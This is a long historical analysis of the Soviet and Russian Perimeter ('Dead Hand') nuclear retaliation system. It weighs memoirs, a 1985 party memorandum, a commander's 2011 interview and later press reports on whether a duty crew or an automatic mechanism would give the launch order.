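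One well-known Soviet case shows that an officer could depart from procedure. Hunt's *The Dead Hand*, another review of Hoffman's book, recounts how a watch station south of Moscow received satellite warnings of incoming American missiles on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, consciously disregarded protocol and reported a false alarm. Hunt overstates his role by writing that he had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack. Petrov could only pass the warning up or decline to vouch for it, and others would have had to act on it.

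Refusing would probably be harder for a Perimeter crew than it was for Petrov. He held back because he thought a satellite signal might be wrong, and if he was mistaken, his superiors were still there to respond. The crew would have no superiors left and would be acting on physical signs of explosions, which leave much less room for doubt. An officer who refused would probably have to do so on the moral ground that killing millions of Americans would no longer save anyone at home. Petrov's example is more encouraging for a crew whose instruments were wrong, because its situation would be closer to his.

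The crew's choice may also matter less than it seems, because other crews may be making the same choice. Podvig writes that the preliminary command authorises "at least one" reserve command post. If three posts held the authority and each crew independently had an even chance of launching, the chance of at least one launch would be seven in eight. In practice the crews' decisions would not be independent, because they would have similar training and similar readings. Even so, each additional post makes retaliation more likely and weakens the protection that any single officer's refusal provides. Yarynich describes the safeguard as "at least one human hand", but with several posts one crew could start the launch even if all the others refused.

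### The argument that Perimeter makes a mistaken launch less likely

Yarynich's defence of the system starts with the leaders in Moscow. By Thompson's account, Soviet planners assumed that after the Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, the leaders would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. Leaders who expect to die, and who believe nobody could retaliate after their deaths, are under great pressure to fire before they know whether the warning is genuine. With Perimeter, they can switch the system on and wait. If the radar has picked up a flock of geese, no explosions follow and the system stands down. If the attack is real, the explosions confirm it, and somebody can respond even if the leaders are dead.

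The argument relies on detonations on a country's own territory being much easier to confirm than launches thousands of kilometres away. "That is why we have the system," Yarynich said. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, likewise told Thompson that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them of revenge. Thompson concludes that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to deter itself.

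This would also explain some of the secrecy, since only Soviet leaders needed to know about a system meant to calm them. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, said the same. But Yarynich thought the secrecy was foolish, and in 2009 he wanted Russia to publicise the system so that it could also deter future enemies.

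The argument is doubtful as a history of why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. The government ordered the command missile in 1974, when the plan was to ride out an attack anyway, so there was little temptation to fire early. Perimeter's restraining effect became valuable only in the early 1980s, when planners moved towards faster launches and warning times shrank. Yarynich joined the project in 1984 and may have mistaken the reason that mattered then for the original one.

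There is also no known case of a Soviet or Russian leader using the system as he describes, by switching it on after an ambiguous warning and waiting. Thompson writes that it filled its role well "during the hottest days of the Cold War," but also that it came into service after some of the most dangerous years. It was not on duty during Petrov's false alarm.

The leaders would also have had to trust Perimeter. Blair (2014), reviewing work by the journalist Eric Schlosser, wrote that neither side in the Cold War could risk riding out an attack, because an enemy could easily kill the decision makers or cut them off from their forces. Blair knew more about Perimeter than almost any other Westerner, yet he included the Soviet Union in that judgment. His remark does not refute Yarynich, because it covers the whole Cold War and Perimeter did not exist for most of it. But Korobushin's remarks on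 how the Rocket Forces had prepared for war also suggest that the men who ran the missiles did not plan to rely on riding out an attack.

A Soviet leader, however, did not need to believe that most of the force would survive, since planners counted on only a small part of it. If leaders mainly wanted to be sure an attack would be punished, a small but reliable response could have been enough to let them wait.

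Perimeter also creates a danger of its own, because it could falsely indicate an attack. RAND, an American policy research institute, examined this as one of three ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently, along with a false alarm in an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. Yarynich argues that Perimeter may make early-warning false alarms less dangerous by allowing leaders to wait. Whether Perimeter makes the world safer on balance depends on which of these effects is larger, and nobody has the data to calculate that.

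Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power failure together made the system register a war. Yarynich dismissed the worry because a person would still have to act. The improbability of such a coincidence also gives some protection, since the leaders would need to have already switched the system on and every line to the General Staff would have to fail.

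A more realistic danger is a real but limited attack. A few warheads might destroy the communications around Moscow without killing the leaders, who might want to stop the war. Every condition on the list would be met, the instruments would be working correctly, and the crew would have the authority to fire everything that survived. Yarynich's reply to Thompson covers errors by the machine, but here the only protection would be officers choosing not to use authority they had correctly received.

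### Who else supports him

Danilevich, Surikov and the reference book that Podvig edited all report, as Yarynich does, that automatic designs were rejected. The book also agrees with him that a person gives the order. Kataev's testimony is the hardest to fit with a duty crew, because he said automatic triggers were at the missiles themselves.

Much of the apparent support for Yarynich's account comes from Yarynich himself. Podvig took most of his reconstruction of the launch sequence from Yarynich's 2003 book, and Podvig (2025) still cites it, including for Soviet procedures of the 1960s. Hoffman knew Yarynich well while researching his own book. According to the review in The Independent, Hoffman's book distinguishes, as Yarynich does, between a fully automatic Dead Hand, which was considered in the early 1980s and then dropped, and Perimeter, which relied on "relatively junior duty officers."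 The obituary essay mentions no other visitor to the bunkers.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports that Thompson drew on former Soviet arms officials and Defense Department documents as well as long talks with Yarynich. In *Wired* he names two other people who confirmed that Perimeter existed, Zheleznyakov and the defence adviser Vitali Tsygichko. Zheleznyakov also agreed with Yarynich about its purpose. Thompson quotes neither of them on the crew or its right to refuse. The contents list of the 1995 study, on the National Security Archive's website, has six entries under Tsygichko's name, but Hines did not count him among his witnesses on the Dead Hand.

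Other former officials would not help. Vladimir Dvorkin, who had also served in the Strategic Rocket Forces, had Thompson shown out of the room in February 2009 almost as soon as Thompson raised the topic. Dvorkin's reaction confirms that the subject was sensitive, but it does not show which version of the last step is correct.

As soon as the *Wired* article appeared, the historian P. D. Smith noticed that it conflicted with the Soviet interviews made public that year. In *the dead hand*, Smith (2009) wrote that the interviews raised the possibility of a launch with no human control at all. Yarynich's testimony deserves more weight than Korobushin's or Kataev's because he put his name to a detailed published account, repeated it for nearly two decades and answered hostile questions about it, while the other two left short remarks that survive in an interviewer's English. The presence of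 a crew is therefore well supported, but the evidence that the crew could refuse to launch comes almost entirely from Yarynich.

### What he could not know after 1992

Yarynich described the system as he had known it up to his retirement. When Thompson asked about the button the crew would use, he said it might by then be a key or some other secure switch, but he was not sure because Russia kept upgrading the equipment. Replacing the button with a key would not matter much, but he also had no way to rule out a change that let the equipment proceed when the crew did nothing, and such a change would overturn his account.

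None of the Americans who wrote about Perimeter in 2009 had better access. Thompson noted that neither Blair nor anyone else in the United States had up-to-date information. Thompson himself wrote that the Dead Hand was still armed, though he told ABC News he believed it was on a lower level of alert. Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine."

Yarynich died in Moscow on 13 December 2012, at 75, of complications after cancer surgery. In November 2018, Interfax reported that Perimeter "has been modernized," as translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*.

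## What a 1985 party memorandum shows about a fully automatic mode

Korobushin, Yarynich and the other witnesses described Perimeter from memory, years after the decisions they recounted. The public record contains only one internal Soviet document on automatic retaliation. Oleg Belyakov, head of the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote it in 1985, the year Perimeter went on combat duty. He discussed how to make the strategic forces more effective and complained, among other things, that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. The complaint is good evidence that no such system was in service at the time, but much weaker evidence about what the equipment could have done.

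### Belyakov's complaint

Podvig published a copy of the memorandum on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In Podvig's translation, Belyakov calls the proposal "extremely important from the military and political point of view." The idea was to create "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top levels of command would activate in a crisis. Belyakov adds in parentheses that this would be done "with a notification to the adversary."

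Podvig does not say in his post where the original is. It may come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the party official who told Hines that automatic triggers were in service, though this is only a guess. Holloway, in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, places those papers in the Hoover Archive in California, and Podvig mentions in a Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) post that he has read them. According to Holloway, Kataev was deputy chief of the Defense Industries Department at the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, so a memorandum by Belyakov could easily have ended up among his files.

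The translation uses the word "automated," which strictly speaking describes a system that leaves the last step to a person. Khodorkovsky's summary uses "fully automatic," which fits the circumstances better. If Yarynich was right, a system in which machines collected the data and officers gave the order went on duty in January 1985. Belyakov would have had little reason to ask for the same thing again, so he presumably wanted a system that did not need the officers.

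### A decision made in advance

Under the ordinary procedure, people send the preliminary command and later issue the launch order. Belyakov's proposal would have kept the first step but had a machine issue the launch order. Podvig presumes that the leaders would have switched on the automatic mode by sending the preliminary command when a crisis began, in what Soviet planners called a "threatening period." Normally they would send it only after the early-warning network had detected an attack.

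The supreme commander could already issue the preliminary command without any warning signal if the forces were on high alert, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the reference book that Podvig edited. Belyakov also wanted everything after that command to happen without human action.

A fully automatic mode would have made the preliminary command much more dangerous. Leaders can send that command on doubtful evidence because, as Podvig explained in 2019, they make no irreversible decision until they have reliable confirmation of an attack. If the command had also armed an automatic launch, they would have been making the most serious decision of the war before they had that confirmation. The system might then have stayed armed throughout a crisis lasting weeks.

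Other Soviet safeguards were designed to make launching harder. According to the same chapter, the command system normally let the supreme commander order a launch only after the early-warning network had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order the central command post to generate that signal by hand, which kept him from starting a war alone. An automatic mode would have kept this protection against a first strike but removed the last person who could stop a mistaken retaliation.

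Belyakov's parenthesis about the adversary explains the benefit he expected. An enemy who knows that retaliation will follow without human orders has nothing to gain by killing the leaders. Podvig compared this to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, which defeats its purpose. The film's machine would have poisoned the whole planet with fallout, whereas Belyakov's would have launched the existing missiles, though Podvig thought that about 200 warheads would have had much the same effect.

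Telling Washington that a machine now controlled the Soviet response would also have been risky. According to the chapter, even putting forces on high alert can look like a willingness to use them and can escalate a crisis. Washington might have taken the announcement as preparation for war, and could not have checked whether it was true.

The parenthesis also shows that at least one senior official who favoured automatic retaliation thought the enemy had to know about it. Since Moscow told nobody about Perimeter, this slightly strengthens the case that Perimeter was not automatic. The inference is limited because Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the system was switched on, so in peacetime he could have kept it as secret as Perimeter was.

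### The version with a timer

The chapter also describes the rejected design in which Perimeter's command missiles would have launched unless an order to stop arrived in time. After a warning of the first signs of an attack, the supreme commander would have activated Perimeter's command station, starting a programmed sequence that the chapter calls the "combat algorithm."

The purpose was to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel it if the warning was false. The procedure that entered service also requires sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but the chapter mentions no such check in the timer version.

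Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders activate the system on a false warning and the stop order has a one in a hundred chance of not getting through. Every such false alarm then carries a one in a hundred chance of nuclear war. If the system also required a report of nuclear explosions, and the chance of a false report was also one in a hundred, the risk would fall to one in ten thousand, provided the two failures were independent.

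According to the chapter, the planners dropped the option because people might have been unable to stop the algorithm. "By all indications," the Soviet Union never deployed a version of Perimeter that could launch the command missiles automatically, and they take off only on a human order.

This is the core of Podvig's reading of the Soviet evidence, but the chapter rests on few sources. According to one of its notes, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system. Its description of the system draws on a 1995 book by Blair, two 1994 publications by Yarynich and a 1996 magazine article by Steven Zaloga, "Russia's Doomsday Machine." Because Yarynich is one of these sources, the chapter is not independent support for his claim that people give the order. The chapter also treats launch on warning as a main Soviet option, but Khromov, the Military-Industrial Commission veteran,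 wrote in Podvig's copy of the book that an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Podvig published Khromov's note in 2019 and agreed with it.

The chapter also suggests that the "guaranteed launch feature" may have been reserved for a heavily protected command centre inside Yamantau Mountain in Bashkiria, which was apparently still unfinished in 1997. The phrase could mean an automatic launch, or only that a crew there could act after the leaders were dead.

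### How far the memorandum can be trusted

Belyakov's memorandum has only one relevant sentence, but it is valuable because it does not depend on Yarynich or on anyone's recollection. Belyakov was also well placed to know, as the party official who supervised the defence industry. Secrecy could keep a Soviet arms negotiator from hearing about Perimeter, but it is hard to see how industry could have built an automatic version without Belyakov's knowledge.

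Belyakov was lobbying, however, and may have played down work already under way. In Podvig's translation, he writes that the proposal had received no "[adequate] attention." Podvig supplied the bracketed word, which allows for some earlier work. But Belyakov would not have lobbied for a system that was already on duty.

The memorandum is most damaging to the account of Kataev, who said that the Dead Hand was operational by the late 1970s. If an automatic trigger had been working by then, the head of the defence industry department would hardly have been asking for one in 1985. Kataev's career suggests how he might have made the mistake. Holloway writes that Kataev had worked as an engineer at the Yuzhnoye bureau, which built the command missile, and joined the Central Committee staff in 1974, the year the government ordered the missile. He could have heard about automatic designs early from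 former colleagues and about Belyakov's proposal later, and confused the two when he spoke to Hines.

Korobushin's account is harder to dismiss. The system he described, which the leaders would activate only in a crisis, is nearly what Belyakov had proposed. He said in December 1992 that it was in place "right now," and the Soviet Union could have adopted the proposal after 1985, so the memorandum does not disprove his account.

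The other testimony makes that unlikely. Akhromeev, who according to Surikov rejected the automatic trigger, remained chief of the General Staff until 1988. Danilevich advised the General Staff until 1990 and said the military had never put the idea into practice. If both accounts are right, the Soviet Union or Russia would have had to build the system between 1990 and the end of 1992, while the country was falling apart. Korobushin more likely described a proposal as if it were a working system, or did not mention the crew.

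Surikov's trigger may be the proposal that Belyakov was defending. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the party approved the design and Akhromeev then rejected it, so a complaint from the party's defence industry department in 1985 would fit. It would also fit a pattern that Burr and Savranskaya draw from the interviews, in which the defence industry used its influence to build weapons that the operational military did not want. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much power, and in this case the military seems to have prevailed. But Belyakov wrote about neglect and did not mention a refusal, and the sentence that Podvig translated does not mention sensors or a timer. No known document connects Belyakov and Surikov.

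The memorandum does not show whether the equipment could already have worked automatically. Podvig's 2006 translation describes a proposal to *create* a system, which suggests that it did not yet exist, but his 2026 summary describes a system that the leaders would *switch* to automatic mode, which suggests that it did. The translation is closer to the document and points against an existing capability, but one verb in an official's complaint is weak evidence. Danilevich's testimony is no clearer. He said that the Soviets had found automatic systems too dangerous and "halted their development," which implies that engineers had at least started.

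### Podvig's statements of 2006 and 2026

In the 2006 post, Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union "never built this automatic Doomsday Machine." A commenter quoted Blair's claim that radio stations near Moscow could launch the command missiles, and through them nearly the whole missile force, "without human intervention." Podvig replied that Blair was mixing up different things, and that the ability to launch individual missiles without their local crews had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. In reply to a comment that cited Wikipedia, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'."

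In September 2026, responding to new reports about the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, he wrote that the ability to work in automatic mode was not entirely new and had "existed back in the 1980s as well." The two statements seem to contradict each other.

Podvig's 2006 and 2026 statements seem to conflict partly because they describe different things. In 2006 he was talking about Perimeter in his narrow sense of a radio link, and in 2026 about the wider command system, including the reserve command posts. He can consistently hold that the link had no automatic response and that a command post could have run automatically.

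His claim that the Soviet Union "never built" an automatic machine is harder to reconcile with a capability that "existed." In the same 2026 post, he writes that the procedure makes automatic operation possible "in principle," because only confirmation of the attack remains once the preliminary command has gone out. If he meant only that the Soviet Union had written the rules a machine would need, but left a person to carry out the last one, that is compatible with the 2006 post. If he meant that the command posts already had circuits that could issue the launch order without an operator, that would contradict both the 2006 post and the chapter's statement that Perimeter never entered service in an automatic configuration.

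The weaker sense is more likely. Podvig links to the 2006 post in his 2026 post without correcting it, and he cites no source for equipment of the stronger kind. He also thinks the distinction matters little at a reserve command post, where an officer might simply turn a key when a red light came on, so he had less reason to be careful about it. He was more cautious when Khodorkovsky reported his view that month, saying only that no documentary evidence showed the Soviet Perimeter ever working in fully automatic mode.

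## The 2011 confirmation by the Strategic Rocket Forces commander

Lieutenant General Sergei Karakaev, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, was the first serving commander known to have confirmed Perimeter in public. Belyakov had been writing to his party superiors, and the other witnesses had left their Soviet posts before they spoke. In an interview with Viktor Baranets, printed in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* on 16 December 2011, Karakaev said that the system existed, was on combat duty, and could get the launch command to missiles that the normal signal could not reach. He did not say who decides to launch. In one English version, he attributes the command to "the system, not people," but this is probably a mistranslation.

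### The wording of the answer

The fullest English text of Karakaev's answer is in *Russian "Perimeter". Dead hand on live button*, a machine translation of a 2018 Russian article. The answer begins, "The system really exists, it is on alert." Karakaev then says that if Russia needs to retaliate but cannot get the signal through to "some part of the launchers," the command will come to the missiles from Perimeter.

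A translation program may have changed individual verbs, but it is unlikely to have invented the condition that the signal fails to reach some of the launchers. This condition is the most informative detail. If the signal misses only some launchers, somebody has presumably sent it, and others may have received it. Karakaev was therefore describing a broken link, and in his example Perimeter delivers an order that already exists. This matches Podvig's narrow use of the name for a radio link. Karakaev mentions no sensors, bunker crew or rules for acting without Moscow, and his example does not require them.

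Karakaev could also have been loosely describing an attack that destroyed Moscow, after which no signal would reach any launcher and the command would start with Perimeter. Even on this reading, he does not explain whether an officer or a circuit would produce the command. He takes the "need" for a retaliatory strike as given and does not say who would establish it.

The phrase "on alert" can also mislead. It almost certainly translates the Russian term for combat duty, which has been Perimeter's status since January 1985. Combat duty means that crews and equipment are ready around the clock, not that the leadership has activated the system. In Korobushin's and Yarynich's accounts, activation happens only in a crisis.

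Later commentators have blurred this distinction. In September 2026 the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov insisted that Perimeter had never been switched off and works day and night all year, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026). This fairly describes combat duty. But if Kazakov meant that the leadership keeps the retaliation procedure permanently activated, he was contradicting people who had far better access to the system.

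### "From the system, not people"

The other English version is in *Russia's secret shield* (Equipo Nizkor, 2017), a human rights group's copy of an article Yuri Nosovsky wrote for the website Pravda.Ru. Nosovsky does not name *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, but he says the interview took place five years earlier, and the quotation opens in nearly the same way.

| | *Russian "Perimeter". Dead hand on live button* | Equipo Nizkor |
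|---|---|---|
| Status | Exists and is on alert | Exists and is on alert |
| When it is needed | Russia must retaliate and the signal cannot reach some launchers | Russia must retaliate |
| What happens | The command "will come" to the missiles from Perimeter | The command "may come" from the system |
| People | Not mentioned | "not people" |

The longer version is more credible. A writer would have had little reason to make up its technical condition about the launchers, especially in an article about a doomsday weapon, and someone shortening the answer for foreign readers could easily have dropped it. The words "not people," however, support Nosovsky's argument. He calls Perimeter a form of artificial intelligence that weighs data from radars, satellites and seismic sensors, and says it launches the missiles unless the command centre cancels the attack.

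Nosovsky does not seem to have had inside knowledge. He concedes that nobody knows exactly how the system works and that all the available information comes with words like "probably" and "possibly." The cancellation feature he describes resembles the timer design that Soviet planners rejected, according to the reference book Podvig edited.

His "may come" could be closer to the original than "will come," since Perimeter is a backup channel and surviving cables or radio links might deliver the order first. Without the last two words, the versions hardly conflict, and in both, Karakaev explains that the launch command can reach the missiles through Perimeter.

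Even if Karakaev did say "not people," the words would not settle the dispute. He might have meant only the silo crews, as Korobushin may have when he said that nobody would push a button. If Karakaev meant the decision itself, he would be the only serving commander on record saying that a machine gives the order, and his statement would be the strongest evidence against Yarynich. That claim is too important to rest on one translated quotation in an article published five years later.

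### A commander showing his force's strength

Karakaev had been commander for about a year and a half. *Karakayev on ICBMs*, a post on a blog about Russian defence, reports that he took command in June and first met the press on 30 November (2010, judging by the day of the week). He said then that all new mobile missiles of the Topol-M family would carry several warheads each, and that a sixth regiment of the silo-based type was about to go on duty at Tatishchevo.

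The 2011 interview came out on 16 December, the day before the Rocket Forces' anniversary. In its headline, Karakaev agreed with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, that Russia could destroy the United States in less than half an hour. He was showing what his force could do, so his brief answer about Perimeter was partly a message to Washington that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation. More detail about crews, sensors and authority would not have strengthened that message.

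Karakaev also had an interest in making the force look good. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011), Podvig's website, reported that month that Karakaev planned eleven missile launches for 2012, four to extend the service life of existing missiles and seven for development programmes. The force had planned ten launches for 2011 but carried out only three, one of which was a space launch. Karakaev counted a December 2010 test in his 2011 total, saying it belonged to the "2011 academic year."

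Counting a launch under a convenient year is a reason to be careful with his statistics, but it does little to undermine his statement about Perimeter. Inventing a system on combat duty would be much harder, because such a system needs missiles, regiments and officers.

Karakaev's later remarks on the size of the force are consistent with the claim. In 2016 he said that the Strategic Rocket Forces had three missile armies with twelve divisions and did not plan to cut any of them. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016), a post on Podvig's site, added that eleven of the divisions had combat missiles and that the twelfth, at Yur'ya, had Perimeter's Sirena command missile, which carries a radio transmitter. A comment under the post describes the Sirena as a Topol with a different payload.

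Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces also lists a post from the day of the interview headed "New command and control system for the Rocket Forces." This news is not evidence that Russia was upgrading Perimeter in 2011. Nothing in Karakaev's answer connects the two, and a new command system for the whole force would presumably carry everyday traffic between headquarters and regiments, whereas Perimeter is for when that traffic stops. If anything, a better ordinary system would leave fewer launchers out of reach and make the situation in Karakaev's example less likely.

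### Timoshenko's different account in the same newspaper

*Komsomolskaya Pravda* also published the article by Mikhail Timoshenko, the retired colonel who described the Cheget terminals. The blog post that summarises it, *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and 'Dead Hand'*, includes a photograph of Dmitry Medvedev as president, which suggests a date between 2008 and 2012. Timoshenko contradicted Karakaev on whether Perimeter was still in service, and said much more about who decides.

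According to Timoshenko, Perimeter's main feature was that it "evaluated the situation and made decisions independently." If its Dead Hand component had reliable sensor readings of a mass nuclear strike and the system had also lost contact with the main command centres of the Rocket Forces, several command missiles would launch. He does not mention a duty crew. He asks how a machine could identify the right moment, and answers that a reliable system of this kind was very difficult to build and that many conditions could block it from working.

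In his description of an ordinary launch, by contrast, people hesitate at every stage. A duty officer at the warning centre wonders whether he is seeing a malfunction or a war, then a general at the central command post passes the alarm upwards. The three elderly leaders consider the hotline, but the American president may be playing golf or in his bunker. Someone finally presses the button, and the missile crews turn their keys. Timoshenko plainly understood that people could be a safeguard, so his failure to mention anyone in the Perimeter bunker was probably not an oversight. He either believed there was no crew or did not know about it.

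It is unclear how much Timoshenko knew. The blogger thought he probably had some first-hand experience but noted that the article did not mention any. His account of the leaders' terminals includes the sort of detail an insider would remember. The wider system, Kazbek, had reached the end of its service life in 1993, and engineers had to patch it. Its designers had used only Soviet parts, but after 1991 most of the microelectronics factories were in other countries, and the rules forbade imported components because they might contain listening devices. Few specialists still knew the whole system. Timoshenko also recalled that in 2000 one candidate for chief designer at the institute responsible for such systems came from a Russian-American computer firm.

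His passage on Perimeter is thinner. The two conditions, nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, match those Blair published in 1993, and Timoshenko cites that year's *New York Times* report, with the wrong date. He names a design bureau and gives dates for the tests, which Blair's article did not, so he had at least one Russian source. The rest could have come from Blair, though Timoshenko leaves out the small team in the bunker. His article is useful on the leaders' communications but is weak evidence that Perimeter works without a human decision.

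He was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about what happened to Perimeter. He writes that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995 under START I, the arms reduction treaty with the United States, at the insistence of its American "friends," a claim the blogger followed with a question mark. Karakaev, who commanded the force that operates the system, said it was on duty in 2011, and Podvig is certain that nobody ever deactivated it.

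The 15A11 silo-based command missile was adapted from an intercontinental missile that Russia retired in the 1990s. If the 15A11 left service with that missile while the mobile Sirena stayed, Timoshenko may have known only the older equipment and concluded that all of Perimeter was gone. This is a guess, but it would mean both men told the truth about the hardware they had in mind.

### What the Russian press and the builders added

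Many articles in the Russian press repeat foreign reporting, though they often look like disclosures because they appear in state newspapers. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, announced in September 2026 that the army had modernised Perimeter, and attributed this conclusion to Danish and British journalists. The experts it quoted were Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear disarmament, and Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy. The parliament's newspaper relied on American accounts.

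The wording of these articles is no guide to how the system works. Rossiyskaya Gazeta calls Perimeter a system of "automatic" retaliation, while Rodina, a magazine from the same publisher, uses "automated." If the editors had been drawing on official information, they would probably have used the same word for the most important part of the description.

Britain's *Daily Star* interviewed Blair and cited Karakaev's confirmation that Perimeter existed, and Russian outlets then reported on the *Daily Star* story. *Russian "Perimeter". Dead hand on live button* combines Karakaev's original 2011 answer with Blair's remarks and comments by Russian experts. A reader could easily take this for several Russian and Western sources confirming one another, but Karakaev's is the only official statement in the article on whether Perimeter exists.

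The Russian experts quoted add little. Alexei Leonkov, an editor at the military magazine Arsenal of the Fatherland, said that sensors would detect a nuclear strike automatically and that a command missile would then "strike back at the enemy." The command missile carries a transmitter and does not strike targets, so Leonkov either spoke carelessly or did not know how the system worked. Another commentator, Vladimir Anokhin, dismissed Perimeter as "a hundred years old" and considered the British article an attempt to frighten people.

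Blair, the American, is the only person in the article who mentions a crew. He told the *Daily Star* that the system was automatic but needed a few people to operate it, who would respond to its signals and would not have to be senior officers. This is close to his 1993 account of a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures," and closer still to what he told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum in 2007, when he called the retaliation "semi-automatic." Blair kept the crew in his account for 25 years, while several Russian writers who borrowed the story left it out.

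Retired officers are often just as brief in the Russian media. In September 2026 the military commentator Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok told Vesti that Perimeter would bring the strategic nuclear forces into action if the enemy had carried out a series of nuclear strikes and there was no contact with the country's leaders. Karakaev had not mentioned the loss of contact, but Blair and Yarynich had already described both conditions. The phrase "bring into action" does not specify whether a person is involved.

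Details that no Western book could have supplied are a better sign of inside knowledge. The technical histories of Perimeter contain many, including the date of the 1974 decree, the factory designations and the places where engineers tested the equipment. They list seven flight tests between 1979 and 1986, six successful and one partly successful, and give the weight of the radio head as 1,412 kilograms. These figures almost certainly came from the organisations that built the missile and its transmitter, the Yuzhnoye bureau in Dnipropetrovsk and the design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute.

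These histories are reliable about what the builders made, but the builders did not write the rules for using it. The command missile launches when it receives an order, and its designers did not need to know whether a general, a lieutenant or a relay would send it. Their testimony describes in detail how the order travels but, like Karakaev's answer, does not identify its source.

The military unit that operates the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen set out its own history on a poster, which the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, found and Podvig published in translation. The poster became public in 2026, but it is closer to an official record than any newspaper feature. According to the poster, the idea of a command post with "absolute" protection and reserve radio channels dates from 1975–1980. A decision of the Military-Industrial Commission on 11 February 1981 led to technical proposals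 for "Grot," a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces. Surveyors measured the conductivity of the rock that year and confirmed its "radio transparency." Construction began after a second decision on 25 January 1982.

The poster supports Yarynich's story of his radio test inside the mountain in November 1983, which had rested on his word alone. It confirms that the builders chose the site partly because radio signals could pass through the rock, and that they were working there by then. The early entries describe a place from which officers could command the missile force if the main post were lost, but do not specify how much those officers could decide.

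### What officials have added since

No later statement by a Rocket Forces commander is known to go beyond Karakaev's answer. Karakaev himself has been more general. TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions*, a report on his interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, quotes him as saying that the control system for troops and weapons "consistently demonstrates its reliability." That system includes everything from field radios to the leaders' terminals, and the remark adds nothing about Perimeter. Viktor Yesin said more in 2018, but he had retired long before.

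In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, who was president when Karakaev gave his interview, threateningly referred to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. As a former president, Medvedev must have known how a launch order works, but he used the Western nickname and did not explain the system.

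Russia's published policies on nuclear deterrence, issued in 2020 and 2024, do not name Perimeter either. Both reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Both also say Russia might use them after an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response, which is the danger that led to Perimeter. Neither document explains what happens if the president is dead. A launch by a duty crew would be consistent with the president's sole authority only if the preliminary command counts as the decision, and the policies do not mention that command.

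Britain has disclosed more than Russia about how it would respond if an attack destroyed its government. Each new prime minister handwrites four copies of a letter, one for the commander of each missile submarine to read in that event. The contents are secret, but the same Russian article that quotes Karakaev lists the instructions a letter is thought to contain, which are to retaliate, to hold back, to use the commander's own judgment or to place the submarine under an ally's command. The British public therefore knows that a person would read the letter and act on it, while Karakaev confirmed only that a Russian order could still get through.

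## What has been said about modernisation since 2018

Karakaev had confirmed only that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 the retired Rocket Forces general Viktor Yesin told the weekly *Zvezda* that the system was working and "had been even improved," according to SB News' *Insurance against apocalypse*, published in a Belarusian state newspaper in December 2026. He also warned that by the time Perimeter was activated, Russia would have few missiles left to receive the launch order.

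Yesin does not seem to have explained what the improvement was. He cannot have meant the finished expansion of Object 1335, because Russia only began buying materials for it on a large scale in the year he spoke. He may have meant the new control equipment that engineers had been developing since the mid-2000s. He had been retired for years, so he may have been repeating what former colleagues told him.

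Yesin's warning about numbers is less damaging to Perimeter than it sounds, because Soviet planners never counted on more than a small part of the force surviving. But he was speaking a few weeks after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that removed the Pershing II from Europe. New American missiles close to Russia would shorten the warning time and leave less of the force intact, which gives an officer worried about numbers a reason to prefer launching before the warheads land. That argument concerns the timing of a launch and doesn't help establish who or what gives Perimeter's order.

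### What Khalin and Andreyev wrote

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, has said much more. Khodorkovsky writes that Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter system and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Podvig also says Khalin took part in the upgrade of Object 1335 after 2005. He is the only named witness who worked on both the Soviet system and its replacement.

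Khalin published in *Veteran-Raketchik* ("Veteran Missileman"), a quarterly for retired members of the Strategic Rocket Forces. It is close to the command, though not an official publication. The spring 2022 issue, on the veterans' website rvsn.info (2022), opens with a Victory Day greeting from Karakaev on behalf of the Rocket Forces' military council, and Defence Ministry press releases fill most of the news pages. The first issue of 2026 (rvsn.info, 2026) has the same mixture.

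The command could hardly have missed a general describing Perimeter in such a paper. No one is known to have rebuked him, and he went on writing. The authorities may have welcomed the publicity as an easy form of deterrence, or they may have thought that only members of the veterans' union read the paper. Either way, their tolerance does not make his articles official statements.

According to The Insider, Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put the Perimeter "automation system" on experimental combat duty. Experimental combat duty is a trial stage in which crews stand real watches with new equipment before the force formally accepts it. Khalin was describing new control equipment being installed in an old bunker. The Russian military uses "automation" for the computers and displays in any command post, so the word is not evidence of an automatic launch.

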